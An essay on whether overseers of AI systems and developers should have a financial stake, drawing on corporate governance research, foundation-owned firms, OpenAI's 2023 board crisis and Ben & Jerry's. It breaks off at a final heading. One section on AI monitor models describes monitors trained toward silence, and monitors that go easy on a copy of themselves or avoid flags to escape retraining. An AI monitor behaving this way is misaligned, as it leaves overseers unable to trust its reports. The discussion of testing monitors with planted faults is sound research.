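# Should those who oversee AI have a stake in the outcome?

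## Control rights, payoff rights and the overseer's incentives

Oversight of artificial intelligence means checking AI systems and the companies that build them, and stopping or correcting them when something is wrong. For example, a company's board can dismiss the chief executive, an outside laboratory can test a model before release, a government agency can forbid the release, and one AI model can monitor another and raise an alarm. Here, "overseer" means any person, body or model with the task of checking an AI system or its developer.

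An overseer's stake is what they gain or lose depending on how the company or system they oversee fares. A director who owns shares in the company grows richer if a new product sells, and so has a financial reason to approve its release. A civil servant on a fixed salary has no such reason. Economists and company lawyers were arguing about stakes long before AI existed. Some hold that people watch carefully only over what they own, while others hold that nobody should judge a matter in which they have money.

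### The two halves of a share

An ordinary company share carries both a control right and a payoff right. A control right is a power to decide, veto, appoint, remove or halt, such as a shareholder's right to vote on directors and on large decisions like mergers. A payoff right is a claim on the gains or losses that follow from a decision, such as a shareholder's claim to part of the company's profits through dividends and the share's sale price. Fees and bonuses can also be payoff rights.

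Most American public companies give each share one vote, which ties control rights to payoff rights. Lenders and employees have mostly fixed claims on a company. Shareholders are its residual claimants, who keep whatever is left after the company has met those claims, so each extra dollar of profit or loss is theirs. Hu and Black (2007) explain in *Hedge Funds, Insiders, and the Decoupling of Economic and Voting Ownership* that this gives shareholders a reason to vote well. Hu and Hamermesh (2024) call this the foundational premise of corporate governance in *The Shareholder Franchise, Transformative Investor Changes, and Motivational Misalignments*, and argue that changes among large investors are increasingly undermining it.

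Separating control rights from payoff rights takes little more than a contract. In a standard share loan, the borrower gets the vote while the lender keeps the dividends and any gain or loss in the share price. An investor can also keep the shares and sign an equity swap, a contract that passes their return to someone else. The investor then has votes but no financial stake in how they are used, which Hu and Black call "empty voting".

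Their main example is the drug maker Mylan's agreement in late 2004 to buy another drug maker, King Pharmaceuticals. King's shares rose on the news and Mylan's fell. The hedge fund Perry, which owned seven million King shares, bought 9.9% of Mylan and hedged away all the risk on that holding, so it could vote for the purchase without losing money if Mylan's shares fell. The more Mylan overpaid for King, the more Perry would make. Mylan dropped the deal over accounting problems at King before any vote. In Hong Kong in 2006, a fund apparently borrowed shares in Henderson Investment, used them to vote down a buyout that other shareholders expected to pass, and bet on the fall in price that followed.

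Neither fund was neutral. Perry had no stake in Mylan but a large one in the deal. A disinterested overseer has control rights and no stake in the outcome, and to know whether someone is disinterested, one has to look at everything they own. "Disinterested" does not mean uninterested or idle, although the main worry about such overseers is that they will be idle.

Some companies deliberately separate control rights from payoff rights. A golden share carries a veto over decisions such as a sale of the company but has little or no economic value. Mission guardians are people who can override investors to protect a company's stated purpose, and the AI developer Anthropic has issued a special class of stock to a trust for this. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company that leaves both votes and dividends with its shareholders, but whose directors must balance shareholders' returns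 with a stated public purpose. An independent verification organization (IVO) is a private body that a government licenses to check AI developers against safety standards. Its power to pass or fail a developer gives it a control right from outside the company. Whether it also has a stake depends on who pays its fees and whether it would lose the next contract by giving a harsh verdict.

### Why the monitor might need to be the owner

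The classic argument for joining control to payoff comes from the economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz, in *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (1972). In their example, two men lift heavy cargo into a truck together, and no one can tell from the weight of the load how hard either one lifted. Each can slacken a little and bear only part of the resulting loss. The team therefore gains from a specialist who watches the workers, directs them, and replaces those who shirk.

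But the specialist can shirk as well, and so could a second specialist hired to watch the first. Alchian and Demsetz propose making the monitor the residual claimant, who keeps what is left after the workers receive their agreed wages. A monitor who shirks then earns less. For the monitoring to be effective, the monitor must also be able to change the team's membership and renegotiate each worker's terms. The monitor therefore holds both control rights and payoff rights, and the arrangement resembles an ordinary owner-run firm.

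The argument is strong when the problem is slack work that lowers the owner's profit. But an owner who looks hard for slack work may still ignore a hazard that raises this year's profit and hurts strangers.

### Fama and Jensen on separating decisions from checks

In most large organisations, the people in charge own little of what they run. Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, ask why such organisations survive if Alchian and Demsetz's reasoning is right. They divide a decision into four steps: proposing it (initiation), approving it (ratification), carrying it out (implementation), and measuring how well it went and handing out rewards (monitoring). They call initiation and implementation, which usually fall to the same people, "decision management", and they call ratification and monitoring "decision control".

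They hypothesise that when managers do not bear the financial results of their decisions, surviving organisations give management and control to different people. Where a few people hold both, they also tend to own the firm. In a small business, for example, only one or two people have the relevant knowledge, so a separate checker would be expensive and ill informed. Owning the business gives those people a financial reason to make good decisions.

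Requiring decision makers to be owners also has drawbacks. A firm that does this must choose them partly for their wealth and willingness to bear risk, rather than for skill alone. Because they then have much of their money in one firm, they are reluctant to take on risky projects that investors with many holdings would welcome. Fama and Jensen think these drawbacks outweigh the benefits in a large firm, where knowledge is spread among many people and the sums are big. Shareholders in such a firm delegate the checking of decisions to a board.

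Fama and Jensen argue that reputation keeps board members honest even when they own little of the company. Most outside directors are senior people in other organisations, and their value in the job market depends on seeming good at control. They would lose far more from a visible failure on a board than the modest fee they earn for serving. The stock market and the threat of a takeover are further checks on the board.

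Nonprofits are a closer comparison for a disinterested overseer because they have no residual claimants. They also have no shares, so an outsider can't buy control and replace bad managers. Fama and Jensen observe that few or no insiders vote on nonprofit boards, and that board members are generally large donors who serve without pay. Their donations are evidence that they care about the organization. University trustees are seldom experts in teaching or research, so they rely on faculty committees and outside peer review for information.

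The paper's evidence is that similar arrangements appear in corporations, partnerships, mutual funds and charities, which is suggestive but does not measure how well any of them work. Fama and Jensen also consider only private organisations, and judge them by whether they survive competition. A developer could survive while imposing risks on people who have no contract with it. Two narrower lessons carry over to AI. The person who approves a decision should not be the person who proposed it, and an approver without shares needs some other reason to review decisions carefully.

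### A small model of the overseer's effort

How much trouble an overseer takes can be put into a toy model. It comes from no published source, and its numbers are arbitrary.

A company is about to launch an AI product. With probability *p* the product has a hidden hazard. The overseer chooses an effort *e* between 0 and 1, which is also her chance of finding the hazard if there is one. Effort costs her *c·e²/2*, so each further bit of diligence costs more than the last. If she finds the hazard and reports it, the company cancels the launch. Three amounts then matter to her:

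- *r*, her reward for the report;
- *g*, her own gain if the launch goes ahead, which she forfeits by reporting;
- *d*, her own loss if the hazard does harm, which she saves by reporting.

Suppose for now that she reports whatever she finds. Her expected payoff is

U(e) = (1 − p)·g + p·[e·r + (1 − e)·(g − d)] − c·e²/2

The first term covers a safe product: it launches and she collects *g*. The bracket covers a hazardous one. With chance *e* she catches it and earns *r*; otherwise it launches, and she gets *g* and suffers *d*. The last term is the cost of effort. Differentiating with respect to *e* gives p(r − g + d) − c·e, and setting that to zero gives her best choice:

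e* = p(r − g + d)/c

If the formula comes out negative, she makes no effort, so the floor is zero (and the ceiling is 1). A flat salary would add a constant to her payoff. The constant vanishes in the differentiation, so a salary has no effect on how hard she looks, however generous it is. With *p* = 0.1 and *c* = 10, the results are:

| Overseer | r | g | d | Effort e* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for reports, no stake | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
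| Same reward, gains from the launch | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Flat salary, no stake | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No reward, suffers from harm | 0 | 0 | 30 | 0.3 |
| Reward, and suffers from harm | 20 | 0 | 30 | 0.5 |

The second and third overseers both make no effort, for different reasons. For the second, the gain from the launch exactly cancels the reward. If that gain were 25 instead of 20, she would lose 5 by reporting a hazard, so she would keep quiet even about one she found by accident. The third overseer, who is salaried, would report such a hazard because she would lose nothing by it, but removing her stake does not give her a reason to look for hazards.

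A share of the gains (*g*) lowers the overseer's effort and a share of the losses (*d*) raises it. An ordinary company share brings both. In this model, Alchian and Demsetz's owner bears all the gains and losses. With a gain of 20 from the launch, a loss of 50 if the hazard does harm, and no reward, her effort is 0.1 × (50 − 20)/10 = 0.3. If nobody else is affected, that is also the best level for everyone together.

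If the same accident does another 40 of damage to outsiders who cannot recover it from the company, the best level rises to 0.1 × (90 − 20)/10 = 0.7, but the owner still chooses 0.3. No division of shares among insiders closes that gap, because none of them bears the extra 40. For the most serious AI hazards, most of the harm could go uncompensated.

The loss *d* need not be money. It can also be damage to a director's reputation or concern for the people at risk. Concern has drawbacks as well as benefits, according to *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats* (Prendergast, 2007), which studies officials who work hard because they care about the job. The paper finds that such officials should be biased. In some agencies they should favour the people they deal with more than their superiors would, and in others they should be more hostile. For a range of agencies, hostile officials produce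 more efficient results. An agency also can't count on the right sort of person applying. If this holds for AI, an agency that wants effort from salaried inspectors may have to accept inspectors who are biased.

### False alarms, skill and the power to act

In the model, the overseer is rewarded only for real hazards, but often nobody else knows whether she looked or what she saw. *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman 2010) gives a simple example. Ann owns a restaurant and hires Bob to check each night that the cash in the till matches the bills. If she pays him a bonus for reporting a mismatch, or for reporting none, he will give whichever report earns the bonus without counting. If she pays him a flat wage, he has no reason to lie, but also no reason to count.

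In Rahman's solution, Ann secretly takes money from the till now and then. On those nights Bob gets his wage only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none, so he has to count to be sure of his wage. The American agency in charge of airport security does something similar when it superimposes images of bombs on inspectors' screens to see who notices.

In a formal version, Robinson watches a worker, Friday, whom the employer secretly tells to slack off one day in ten. Robinson earns 1/0.9, or about 1.11, for correctly reporting work and 1/0.1, or 10, for correctly reporting slacking. If he watches, he expects to earn 0.9 × 1.11 + 0.1 × 10 = 2. If he rests, he saves effort worth 1 and earns 1 on average from a blind guess either way. That also totals 2, so he loses nothing by watching and reporting honestly. The payment for correctly reporting slacking must rise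 as tests become rarer, reaching 100 for a test one day in a hundred. The scheme can fail if Friday tells Robinson about his instructions, as Rahman acknowledges.

This answers Alchian and Demsetz directly, because Robinson owns nothing. In Rahman's example, ownership would even be harmful, because an owner who checked Friday's work after it was finished would pay Friday's wage out of his own profit. He would therefore do better never to confirm that Friday had worked, at least if the two would not meet again.

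The model also assumes that effort turns into discovery at the same rate for everybody. Weiss, in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, doubts this for AI companies. He distinguishes the harm decision makers do to the public when they see a danger and profit by ignoring it (conflict costs) from the harm they do when they mean well but misjudge the danger (competence costs). Taking away an overseer's shares reduces conflict costs but does not make her better at judging the technology.

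The skills that matter depend on the product. Weiss imagines an AI that controls nuclear missiles. The consequences of losing control of it are obvious, but judging how likely that is takes technical knowledge. A program that picks music is easy to understand, but its slow effect on culture is hard to foresee. Founders have the advantage in the missile case because they have spent years working on the technology, and outside directors rarely catch up.

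An outsider who knows that the founders profit from a launch, and who cannot check their claims, may wrongly block a feature that they truthfully say is safe. The outsider has little reason to doubt a founder's warning that a product is dangerous, because the warning runs against the founder's interest. Weiss concludes that where the danger is mainly technical, profit-seeking founders might be the better judges. That follows only if their knowledge outweighs their temptation, and knowledge also makes it easier to hide things. Fama and Jensen's example of university trustees suggests leaving the decision with outsiders instead, and giving them their own channels of information from the staff.

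Finally, in the model, a report can stop the launch. In practice, an overseer with formal authority may not be able to do so. Weiss gives the example of an investor who threatens to cut off a startup's money unless it releases its product at once. The overseer in charge wants only what is best for society. A safety feature would raise the product's social value from 5 to 15, but there is no time to build it. Closing the company is worth 0, so she releases the unsafe version, and society loses 10 compared with the safe version. This happens despite her good motives, because she has no other source of funds.

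### Bias, effort and competence

Any overseer, from a company director to a piece of software, therefore faces three tests:

- **Bias:** does the overseer gain by reaching one verdict rather than another?
- **Effort:** what does the overseer gain by looking hard, or lose by not looking?
- **Competence:** does the overseer have the skill and the access to find a hazard and understand it?

Passing one test does not help an overseer pass the others, and can make it harder. A director who sells all her shares becomes less biased, but she may lose a reason to work hard, and she knows no more about the product. An engineer on the project may be competent but biased. The long dispute over auditors being paid by the companies they audit is mostly about bias, while complaints about underpaid inspectors tend to be about effort. Harm to outsiders complicates the first two tests, because an overseer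 who shares in the company's losses may still bear only a small part of the damage.

### When the overseer is itself a model

AI developers also use models to check other models. The policy model does the work, such as writing code, running commands or answering customers. The monitor model reads what the policy model does, or the reasoning it writes before acting, and flags problems.

Neither model draws a salary or owns shares. The nearest thing to a payoff right is reward in training, a score that a developer's procedure gives to a model's output. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make high-scoring kinds of output more likely. The toy model's symbols carry over fairly well. If a monitor scores higher whenever the policy model finishes its task, training pushes the monitor towards silence, as *g* does. Points for correct flags correspond to *r*, and a penalty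 for missed problems corresponds to *d*. A score that never varies, much like a flat salary, favours no behaviour over another. Points for every flag, right or wrong, produce false alarms like Bob's, and a developer can plant known faults in the policy model's work for the same reason Ann takes money from the till.

"Stake" here describes which outputs training has favoured, so a model can have one without wanting anything. Another kind of stake is conceivable. A monitor that is a copy of the policy model might treat it leniently, or a monitor might have acquired an aim in training that a flag would set back, for instance if flags lead to both models being retrained. Experiments are needed to tell whether a given monitor has such leanings, and the answer may not hold for its successor. Both kinds of stake can remain after training ends. A monitor in daily use may receive no reward, but its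 earlier rewards still shape what it flags.

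## Companies controlled by foundations and golden shares

Some large companies have for decades at least partly separated voting control from the right to profits. For example, foundations control the Danish brewer Carlsberg and the drug maker Novo Nordisk, and the companies' other shareholders cannot vote out the foundations' directors. Economists have compared the profits of such companies with those of ordinary ones, which provides some evidence of how well people oversee a company when their own income doesn't depend on its performance.

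The general name for these arrangements is steward-ownership. The Dutch bank Triodos describes two principles: a financial stake in the company brings no control over it, and profit is a means to the company's purpose. The stewards, who hold the votes, can be founders, employees or outsiders with some tie to the mission. They cannot sell their control or leave it to their heirs.

### Who votes, who profits and who can veto

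The golden share model is an American version, which Thomas (2022), in *Golden Shares and Social Enterprise*, describes from the charters of two small companies, the clothing maker Ziel and the art seller Creative Action Network. Both are public benefit corporations, and they issue four kinds of share:

- **Voting common shares** go only to insiders such as founders, employees and suppliers. They generally pay no dividends, and a holder who leaves must give them up for their nominal value.
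- **Non-voting common shares** can go to directors and staff as part of their pay. They carry a capped part of the profits, for instance 10%.
- **Preferred shares** go to investors, who receive dividends until the company buys the shares back at a set multiple of their original price, such as five times. Investors have no ordinary vote but may be able to block a merger or a new share issue.
- **The golden share** goes to an outside foundation and pays nothing. Its holder can veto a sale or liquidation of the company, a change to its stated public benefit, and any change that would give votes to outsiders or profits to the voting shares.

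Ziel's charter requires the golden share's holder to be a disinterested overseer. The holder must have no economic beneficiaries, and the people who decide how to use the veto may not benefit from the decision. The Swiss-based Purpose Foundation, which promotes steward-ownership, holds golden shares in several companies. At one of them, the search engine Ecosia, it can block any use of the profits other than fighting deforestation.

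The veto lets its holder stop a sale, but not dismiss a manager or withdraw a dangerous product. Thomas points out that the model doesn't require managers to put the mission first, and investors can't remove managers who neglect it. He proposes writing measurable targets into the charter and giving investors more power if the company misses them.

### Novo Nordisk, Bosch and Patagonia

Three better-known companies divide votes and equity in different ways. The figures come from the Novo Nordisk Foundation (2025) for Novo Nordisk, Thomsen's *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2018) for the engineering company Bosch, and Triodos for the clothing company Patagonia.

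| Company | Who controls the votes | Who has the equity or profits |
|---|---|---|
| Novo Nordisk | The foundation, with over 70% | The foundation has over 25% of the shares; other investors have the rest |
| Bosch | A separate management company | A charitable foundation has almost all the equity and no votes |
| Patagonia | A perpetual trust, with all of them | A charitable collective receives all the profits |

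Bosch and Patagonia each have one body that votes and another that collects the profits. Thomsen thinks Bosch's arrangement is probably a response to tax policy, because the company's home state in Germany exempts foundations from tax only if they stay out of management.

The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls Novo Nordisk through its votes and also collects dividends from it, so it has a financial stake in the company. Many other Danish foundations are in the same position with the companies they control. If Novo Nordisk's dividends fall, the foundation has less to give away, but it bears only part of any loss because other investors own most of the shares.

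Danish foundations own shares in the companies they control, but their directors receive no shares or options. The directors receive a fixed fee, which averages a little over $13,000 a year, and one in ten receives nothing, according to *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2018). A director may still want the company to sell more because she cares about the research its dividends pay for, and a fixed fee does not remove that motive.

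Thomsen also describes a German arrangement in which a family foundation is a general partner in a business. The foundation holds the votes and receives a fixed fee, with no claim on the profits, but it is fully liable for the firm's debts. In the toy model's terms, it has a loss *d* and no gain *g*, which ought to make it careful. But these foundations usually own little, so creditors could not recover much from them. The arrangement is presumably meant to protect the founding family from liability.

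### How foundation-owned firms perform

If people watch carefully only what they own, foundation-owned firms should do badly. Thomsen's review covers the studies that have tested this, most of which compare return on assets (profit as a percentage of everything the company owns) or return on equity (profit as a percentage of the shareholders' capital). Thomsen wrote or co-wrote many of the Danish studies and wants governments to encourage foundations that own companies.

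In his own first study, of the 300 largest non-financial companies in Denmark from 1982 to 1992, he found no significant difference in returns or sales growth between foundation-owned firms and others. Thomsen and Rose then examined 171 companies listed in Copenhagen from 1996 to 1999, including 20 controlled by foundations, and again found similar results. Børsting and colleagues included small, unlisted firms in their study, which covered 2000 to 2012. Large foundation-owned firms had a higher return on assets than other large firms, but small ones had a lower return than other small firms. Foundation-owned firms also grew more slowly, by 4.8% a year against 6.7% for other firms.

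The German results are a little worse. Draheim and Franke matched foundation-owned firms with others of similar size in the same industry, and found that the foundation-owned firms had a significantly lower return on equity. Their return on assets was also lower, but not significantly so. Draheim and Franke link the difference partly to the foundation-owned firms' larger workforces and lower borrowing.

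Similar average profits don't prove that foundation ownership is harmless, because founders are more likely to put a thriving company under a foundation than a failing one. Hansmann and Thomsen doubt that this head start explains much, since the typical company in their sample had been under a foundation for more than fifty years. But an earlier study by Thomsen found that foundation-owned firms' relative performance worsened with age, as one would expect if a head start were wearing off.

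Other factors also distort the comparison. Foreign buyers often take over profitable Danish companies, which then drop out of the comparison group, while foundations usually refuse to sell. A foundation short of capital may also fund only its best projects, so its average return looks high even though it has passed up other worthwhile investments.

Kuhn and Thomsen dealt with selection more directly by comparing firms that changed to foundation ownership with similar firms that did not, before and after the change. They found no significant effect on performance. This is better evidence than a comparison of averages, but the test could miss a small effect or one that takes decades to appear.

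### Distance between the foundation and the company

Hansmann and Thomsen avoid part of the selection problem by comparing foundation-owned firms with one another. They studied 110 Danish firms from 2003 to 2008, each with a foundation that held more than half the votes. In some, the same people sat on the boards of both the foundation and the firm, and the foundation had no office of its own, while in others the foundation was a separate organisation.

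They gave each firm one point for each of these features:

- no more than two foundation directors sit on the company's board;
- the company has other, private shareholders;
- its shares trade on the stock exchange;
- the foundation owns more than one company;
- the foundation has a different address from the company;
- the foundation's charter includes a general charitable purpose.

The highest possible score is five, because under the study's definitions a firm can't have both private and listed outside shares. Each extra point was associated with a return on assets about 1.1 percentage points higher, a large difference given that the average return was 5%. Firms with higher scores were also more likely to replace their chief executives, with some signs that this link was stronger where profits were poor.

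Returns were highest where up to a quarter of the foundation's directors, usually one or two people, also sat on the company's board, and lower where none did. Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that one or two shared members keep the foundation informed without making it judge its own work. This fits the earlier distinction between bias and competence, since an overseer can be too removed from a company to know what is going on there.

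Profitable companies might be better able to afford separate boards and offices. To check, Hansmann and Thomsen calculated the 1998 scores of 84 firms. Those scores predicted profits in 2003–2008. Profits in 1998 did not predict higher scores later, though they acknowledge that a single year's profits are a noisy measure. They also argue that most founders set up their boards according to family circumstances and friendships, so the differences were largely accidental. But if better founders also tended to design better boards, distance and profits would be linked even if distance had no effect.

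Hansmann and Thomsen think these directors make an effort because they come to see themselves as the founder's heirs, with a duty to keep the company successful. With their data, they can't distinguish this from the simpler explanation that distant boards judge managers more objectively. Fama and Jensen argued that outside directors want to protect their value in the job market, but that motive is probably weaker here because the average Danish foundation director is 64 and near the end of a career.

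All these studies measure profit. None of them tests whether a foundation would stop a profitable product that harmed outsiders.

### Novo Nordisk's new board

Novo Nordisk makes the diabetes and weight-loss drugs Ozempic and Wegovy. Its share price began falling in mid-2024 as competition grew. The foundation asked for more seats on the company's board and said a faster change of chief executive was needed, according to Nordic Life Science's *Lars Rebien Sørensen joins the board of directors of Novo Nordisk*. Mike Doustdar took over as chief executive in 2025.

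In October 2025 the company's board wanted to add a few people with new skills and keep some continuity, while the foundation wanted to replace much more of the board. The board gave way, citing the foundation's majority of the votes in a statement that Pharmaceutical Executive (2025) published. The company's chair, vice chair and five other directors stepped down at a special shareholders' meeting on 14 November. Lars Rebien Sørensen, the foundation's chair and the company's chief executive from 2000 to 2016, also became the company's chair.

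Other investors could do little because the foundation controlled 77% of the votes at the meeting. Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, abstained, and the Californian teachers' pension fund CalSTRS voted against the foundation's candidates, according to Particle.news' *Novo Nordisk Foundation Installs Lars Rebien Sørensen as Chair After Shareholder Vote*. BioSpace reported that Sørensen plans to stay for two to three years and told investors that this was not the governance the foundation wanted for the future.

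A year later the business looked somewhat better. In November 2026 the company forecast that sales and adjusted operating profit for the year would rise or fall by no more than 2%, after earlier warning of a fall of up to 6%. Morningstar's *Novo Nordisk Lifts Outlook as Rollout of Wegovy Weight-Loss Pill Continues* (2026) reported that the company's new weight-loss pill was selling faster than analysts expected, but that the American drug maker Eli Lilly had taken market share from its injections. Third-quarter operating profit before adjustments fell 9% at constant exchange rates because of write-downs, according to Novo Nordisk's *Novo raises full-year outlook on continued GLP-1 momentum*.

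The finance chief also announced his departure that day. *Otte udskiftninger på to år* (Jeppesen and Vestergaard, 2026) lists him as the eighth member of the executive team to leave or announce an exit since spring 2025. It is too early to credit or blame the new board for the results. The pill went on sale only weeks after the board arrived, so most of the work on it came earlier.

The foundation did step in, but over growth and the share price, which an ordinary large shareholder would also have cared about. Triodos notes that the new chief executive wanted the company to "think more like Amazon" and market its drugs more aggressively.

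### Who disciplines the steward?

Critics object that nobody disciplines the boards of foundations that control companies. Most Danish foundation boards choose their own successors, and outsiders generally have no standing to sue them for poor management. The Danish regulator can replace directors for gross violations of the law or the foundation's charter, but not for running a company badly. Hansmann and Thomsen know of only one recent case in which it replaced directors.

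The history of Denmark's savings banks supports the objection. A 1988 law let them convert into listed companies under foundation control. Of the 17 that did, only 6 survived to 2009, and some failed in the 2008 financial crisis after taking excessive risks. Observers partly blamed poor monitoring by the foundations. The law had required most of a foundation's directors to sit on the bank's board too, so they were largely monitoring themselves. Parliament dropped that rule in 2011.

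Bøhren and Josefsen, whose study Thomsen reviews, found that Norway's savings banks, which had no owners, earned 0.88% on their assets from 1985 to 2002, compared with 0.32% for banks owned by shareholders. The savings banks had also been more cautious before the Norwegian banking crisis. However, their boards were still accountable, because depositors and other groups elected the representatives who chose the directors.

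Outside appointment may matter less than that contrast suggests. Thomsen reports that Danish foundations whose directors are appointed by outsiders perform no better than those that choose their own, and possibly slightly worse. The evidence is against the strong form of the objection, that stewards without owners will neglect the company. It is less reassuring about bad boards, because averages are a poor guide to how long the worst ones last. If Novo Nordisk's foundation has chosen the wrong directors, the other shareholders will have to wait until the foundation decides to replace them.

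### What carries over to AI developers

The Danish evidence makes it plausible that people on modest fixed fees can oversee a large company competently for decades. It also favours giving the foundation a board that is separate from the company's but shares one or two well-informed members with it, and the power to replace directors as well as veto a sale. AI developers have adopted related structures. The OpenAI Foundation holds equity in the company it controls, as the Novo Nordisk Foundation does, while Anthropic's Class T stock gives a trust votes but no share of the profits, which is closer to Patagonia's arrangement.

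But most Danish founders wanted their companies to prosper, so a director loyal to the founder usually has good reason to pursue profit. An AI developer's stewards may have to give up profit to prevent harm, and the success of Danish breweries and drug makers is weak evidence that they would.

The other large difference is money. Foundation-owned firms tend to borrow little and grow slowly, partly because foundations don't want to dilute their control by issuing shares. The average company in Hansmann and Thomsen's sample had assets of about $500 million. Many Danish foundations kept control by selling outsiders shares with fewer votes, but Thomsen reports that large institutional investors now refuse to buy new issues of such shares.

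Ziel's founder told researchers that many investors worried about their returns and were reluctant to fund a company in which they had no vote. The Purpose Foundation puts total investment in steward-owned companies at over 250 million euros, but a single leading AI developer needs billions. Like the investor in Weiss's example, whoever supplies that money can put pressure on the stewards without holding any votes.

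## OpenAI's nonprofit board and the Ben &amp; Jerry's precedent

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The board had full legal control of the company, and most of its members owned no part of it. Five days later the board reinstated Altman, and most of the directors left. The people who made the board back down had money at stake, and the company could not do without their work or their computers.

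### Who controlled OpenAI in 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. In 2019 it moved its business into a for-profit company so that it could accept $1 billion from Microsoft, but the nonprofit's directors kept control of that company. The directors elected one another, so investors had no say in choosing them. Microsoft later committed up to $13 billion and held 49% of the company. Investors and employees could earn only a fixed multiple of what they put in, with any further profit going to the nonprofit. Weiss doubts that such caps restrain large technology companies, because they often invest to get early access to new technology or to do business with the startup.

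*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) says that the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit appear to have had no duty except to its mission of building safe artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work) for the benefit of all humanity. A notice advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". Only a minority of the directors could have a financial interest in the company.

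Three of the six directors worked at OpenAI: Altman, board chair Greg Brockman, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Helen Toner, an AI researcher at Georgetown University, Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive, and Tasha McCauley, a management scientist at the RAND Corporation. These three and Sutskever removed Altman. Of the four, only Sutskever owned a stake in OpenAI. His stake was worth about $7 billion by May 2026, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

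### The dismissal and its reversal

Much of what is known about the board's side comes from a trial in spring 2026. Elon Musk, a co-founder who left the board in 2018, had sued OpenAI for abandoning its nonprofit roots. Sutskever testified that he had been thinking for at least a year about removing Altman. At the board's request, he had compiled a 52-page document accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Press reports at the time also described worries that Altman was releasing products too quickly.

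On Friday 17 November the directors fired Altman in a video call. Nobody disputed their legal power to fire him. They gave Microsoft a few minutes' notice, and Brockman resigned in protest.

The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Toner testified that Murati's conversations with the directors had been a significant factor in their decision to dismiss Altman. But The Verge (2026) reported that Murati did not tell her staff this and wanted the board to "legitimize" the dismissal before she would serve. Toner thought Murati herself had a pivotal part to play in legitimizing it, but the directors could not make her defend them.

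Over the weekend Microsoft and other investors, led by Thrive Capital, pressed for Altman's return. Thrive was due to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put that sale in doubt. Many employees therefore had a direct financial reason to want him back. OpenAI's chief strategy officer told the directors that it could not be their duty to let the company die. One of them replied that the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission.

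Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had lawyers draw up papers for a new company that could employ OpenAI's staff. California Insider reported that he testified he feared they would leave in large numbers, which would be very bad for both companies. On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, former head of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would join it with colleagues to lead a new research team. This made a mass resignation far less risky for the staff, who could expect to continue the same work elsewhere.

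The directors, also looking for a way out, talked to Anthropic about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Toner testified that she thought the merger was worth considering among a set of difficult options.

On Monday about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Murati and Sutskever were among them. The board could legally refuse, but it would have been left with a company that had almost no staff. On Wednesday it announced Altman's reinstatement. D'Angelo stayed, two new directors joined him, and Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings. At the trial, Musk's lawyer questioned Altman about his conditions for returning. According to California Insider, they included removing the old board and vetting a new one with Nadella's approval.

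### Too little or too much

Fried and Reiter of Harvard Law School think the structure itself makes such crises more likely. A company can tie its managers' pay to profit, but nobody can measure benefit to humanity well enough to pay mission guardians by it. Most critics therefore expect guardians to do too little, like the salaried overseer in the toy model. Founders, investors, commercial partners and employees with shares all push for profit, and the guardians have no financial reason to resist them.

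Fried and Reiter accept that this can happen, but they argue that guardians may also do too much. Guardians who choose their own successors answer to nobody, so nobody can stop them from taking the mission to extremes or confusing it with a personal cause. They can then cost investors a great deal and also set back the mission as they themselves understand it, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble". If guardians harmed investors but advanced the mission, the arrangement would arguably have worked as intended.

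Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only known companies to have combined profit-seeking investors with guardians whose mission conflicts sharply with profit. At Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, investors could not remove the guardians, and the arrangement broke down publicly at both companies. It has not done so at Anthropic, where a large enough majority of stockholders can end the guardians' trust.

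Fried and Reiter predict that few companies will copy the first two. They also warn regulators not to rely on guardians at one or two AI developers, because competitors would rush to pursue any profitable projects those developers gave up.

### Ben & Jerry's

In 2000, Unilever bought all the shares of Ben & Jerry's, a Vermont ice-cream maker with a long record of progressive campaigning, and agreed to leave some powers with an independent board. Nine of the eleven directors chose their own successors. The board had primary responsibility for the company's social mission and could block uses of the trademark that it reasonably judged damaging to the brand. Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations.

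For two decades, the two sides kept their quarrels private. The board says its objections in 2008 saved a Vermont factory that the chief executive wanted to close.

In July 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew the contract of its Israeli licensee, Avi Zinger. The board had insisted on this over Unilever's objections because Zinger sold the ice cream in territories that Israel has controlled since 1967, which the board considered contrary to the company's values. Israeli law forbade him to refuse customers there while selling in Israel. The chief executive added a sentence to the announcement promising that the brand would stay in Israel, and the board publicly disowned that sentence.

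At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and Zinger sued. In June 2022 Unilever settled with him by giving him the rights to the business in Israel and the territories, so he can now sell there indefinitely, although the directors had wanted to end those sales.

Ben & Jerry's independent directors sued Unilever over the transfer, settled, and sued again in 2024. Unilever moved its ice-cream brands into a separate company, Magnum, in 2025. Magnum imposed a nine-year term limit that disqualified the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two other independent directors. The rest resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. In early 2026 the former directors asked a court to let them challenge these changes.

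The case fits Fried and Reiter's argument well, but the damage is harder to measure than they suggest. Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value around the time of the announcement, but it also published disappointing results then. Its chief executive announced his retirement in 2022, but this followed a failed bid for the drug maker GSK's consumer business and the arrival of an activist investor on the board.

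The directors did gain something. Zinger did not get the English-language trademarks. In the settlement, Unilever promised $5 million for human rights and humanitarian groups and agreed to buy almonds from Palestinian farmers, though the two sides later fought over both promises. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

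### Was the missing stake to blame?

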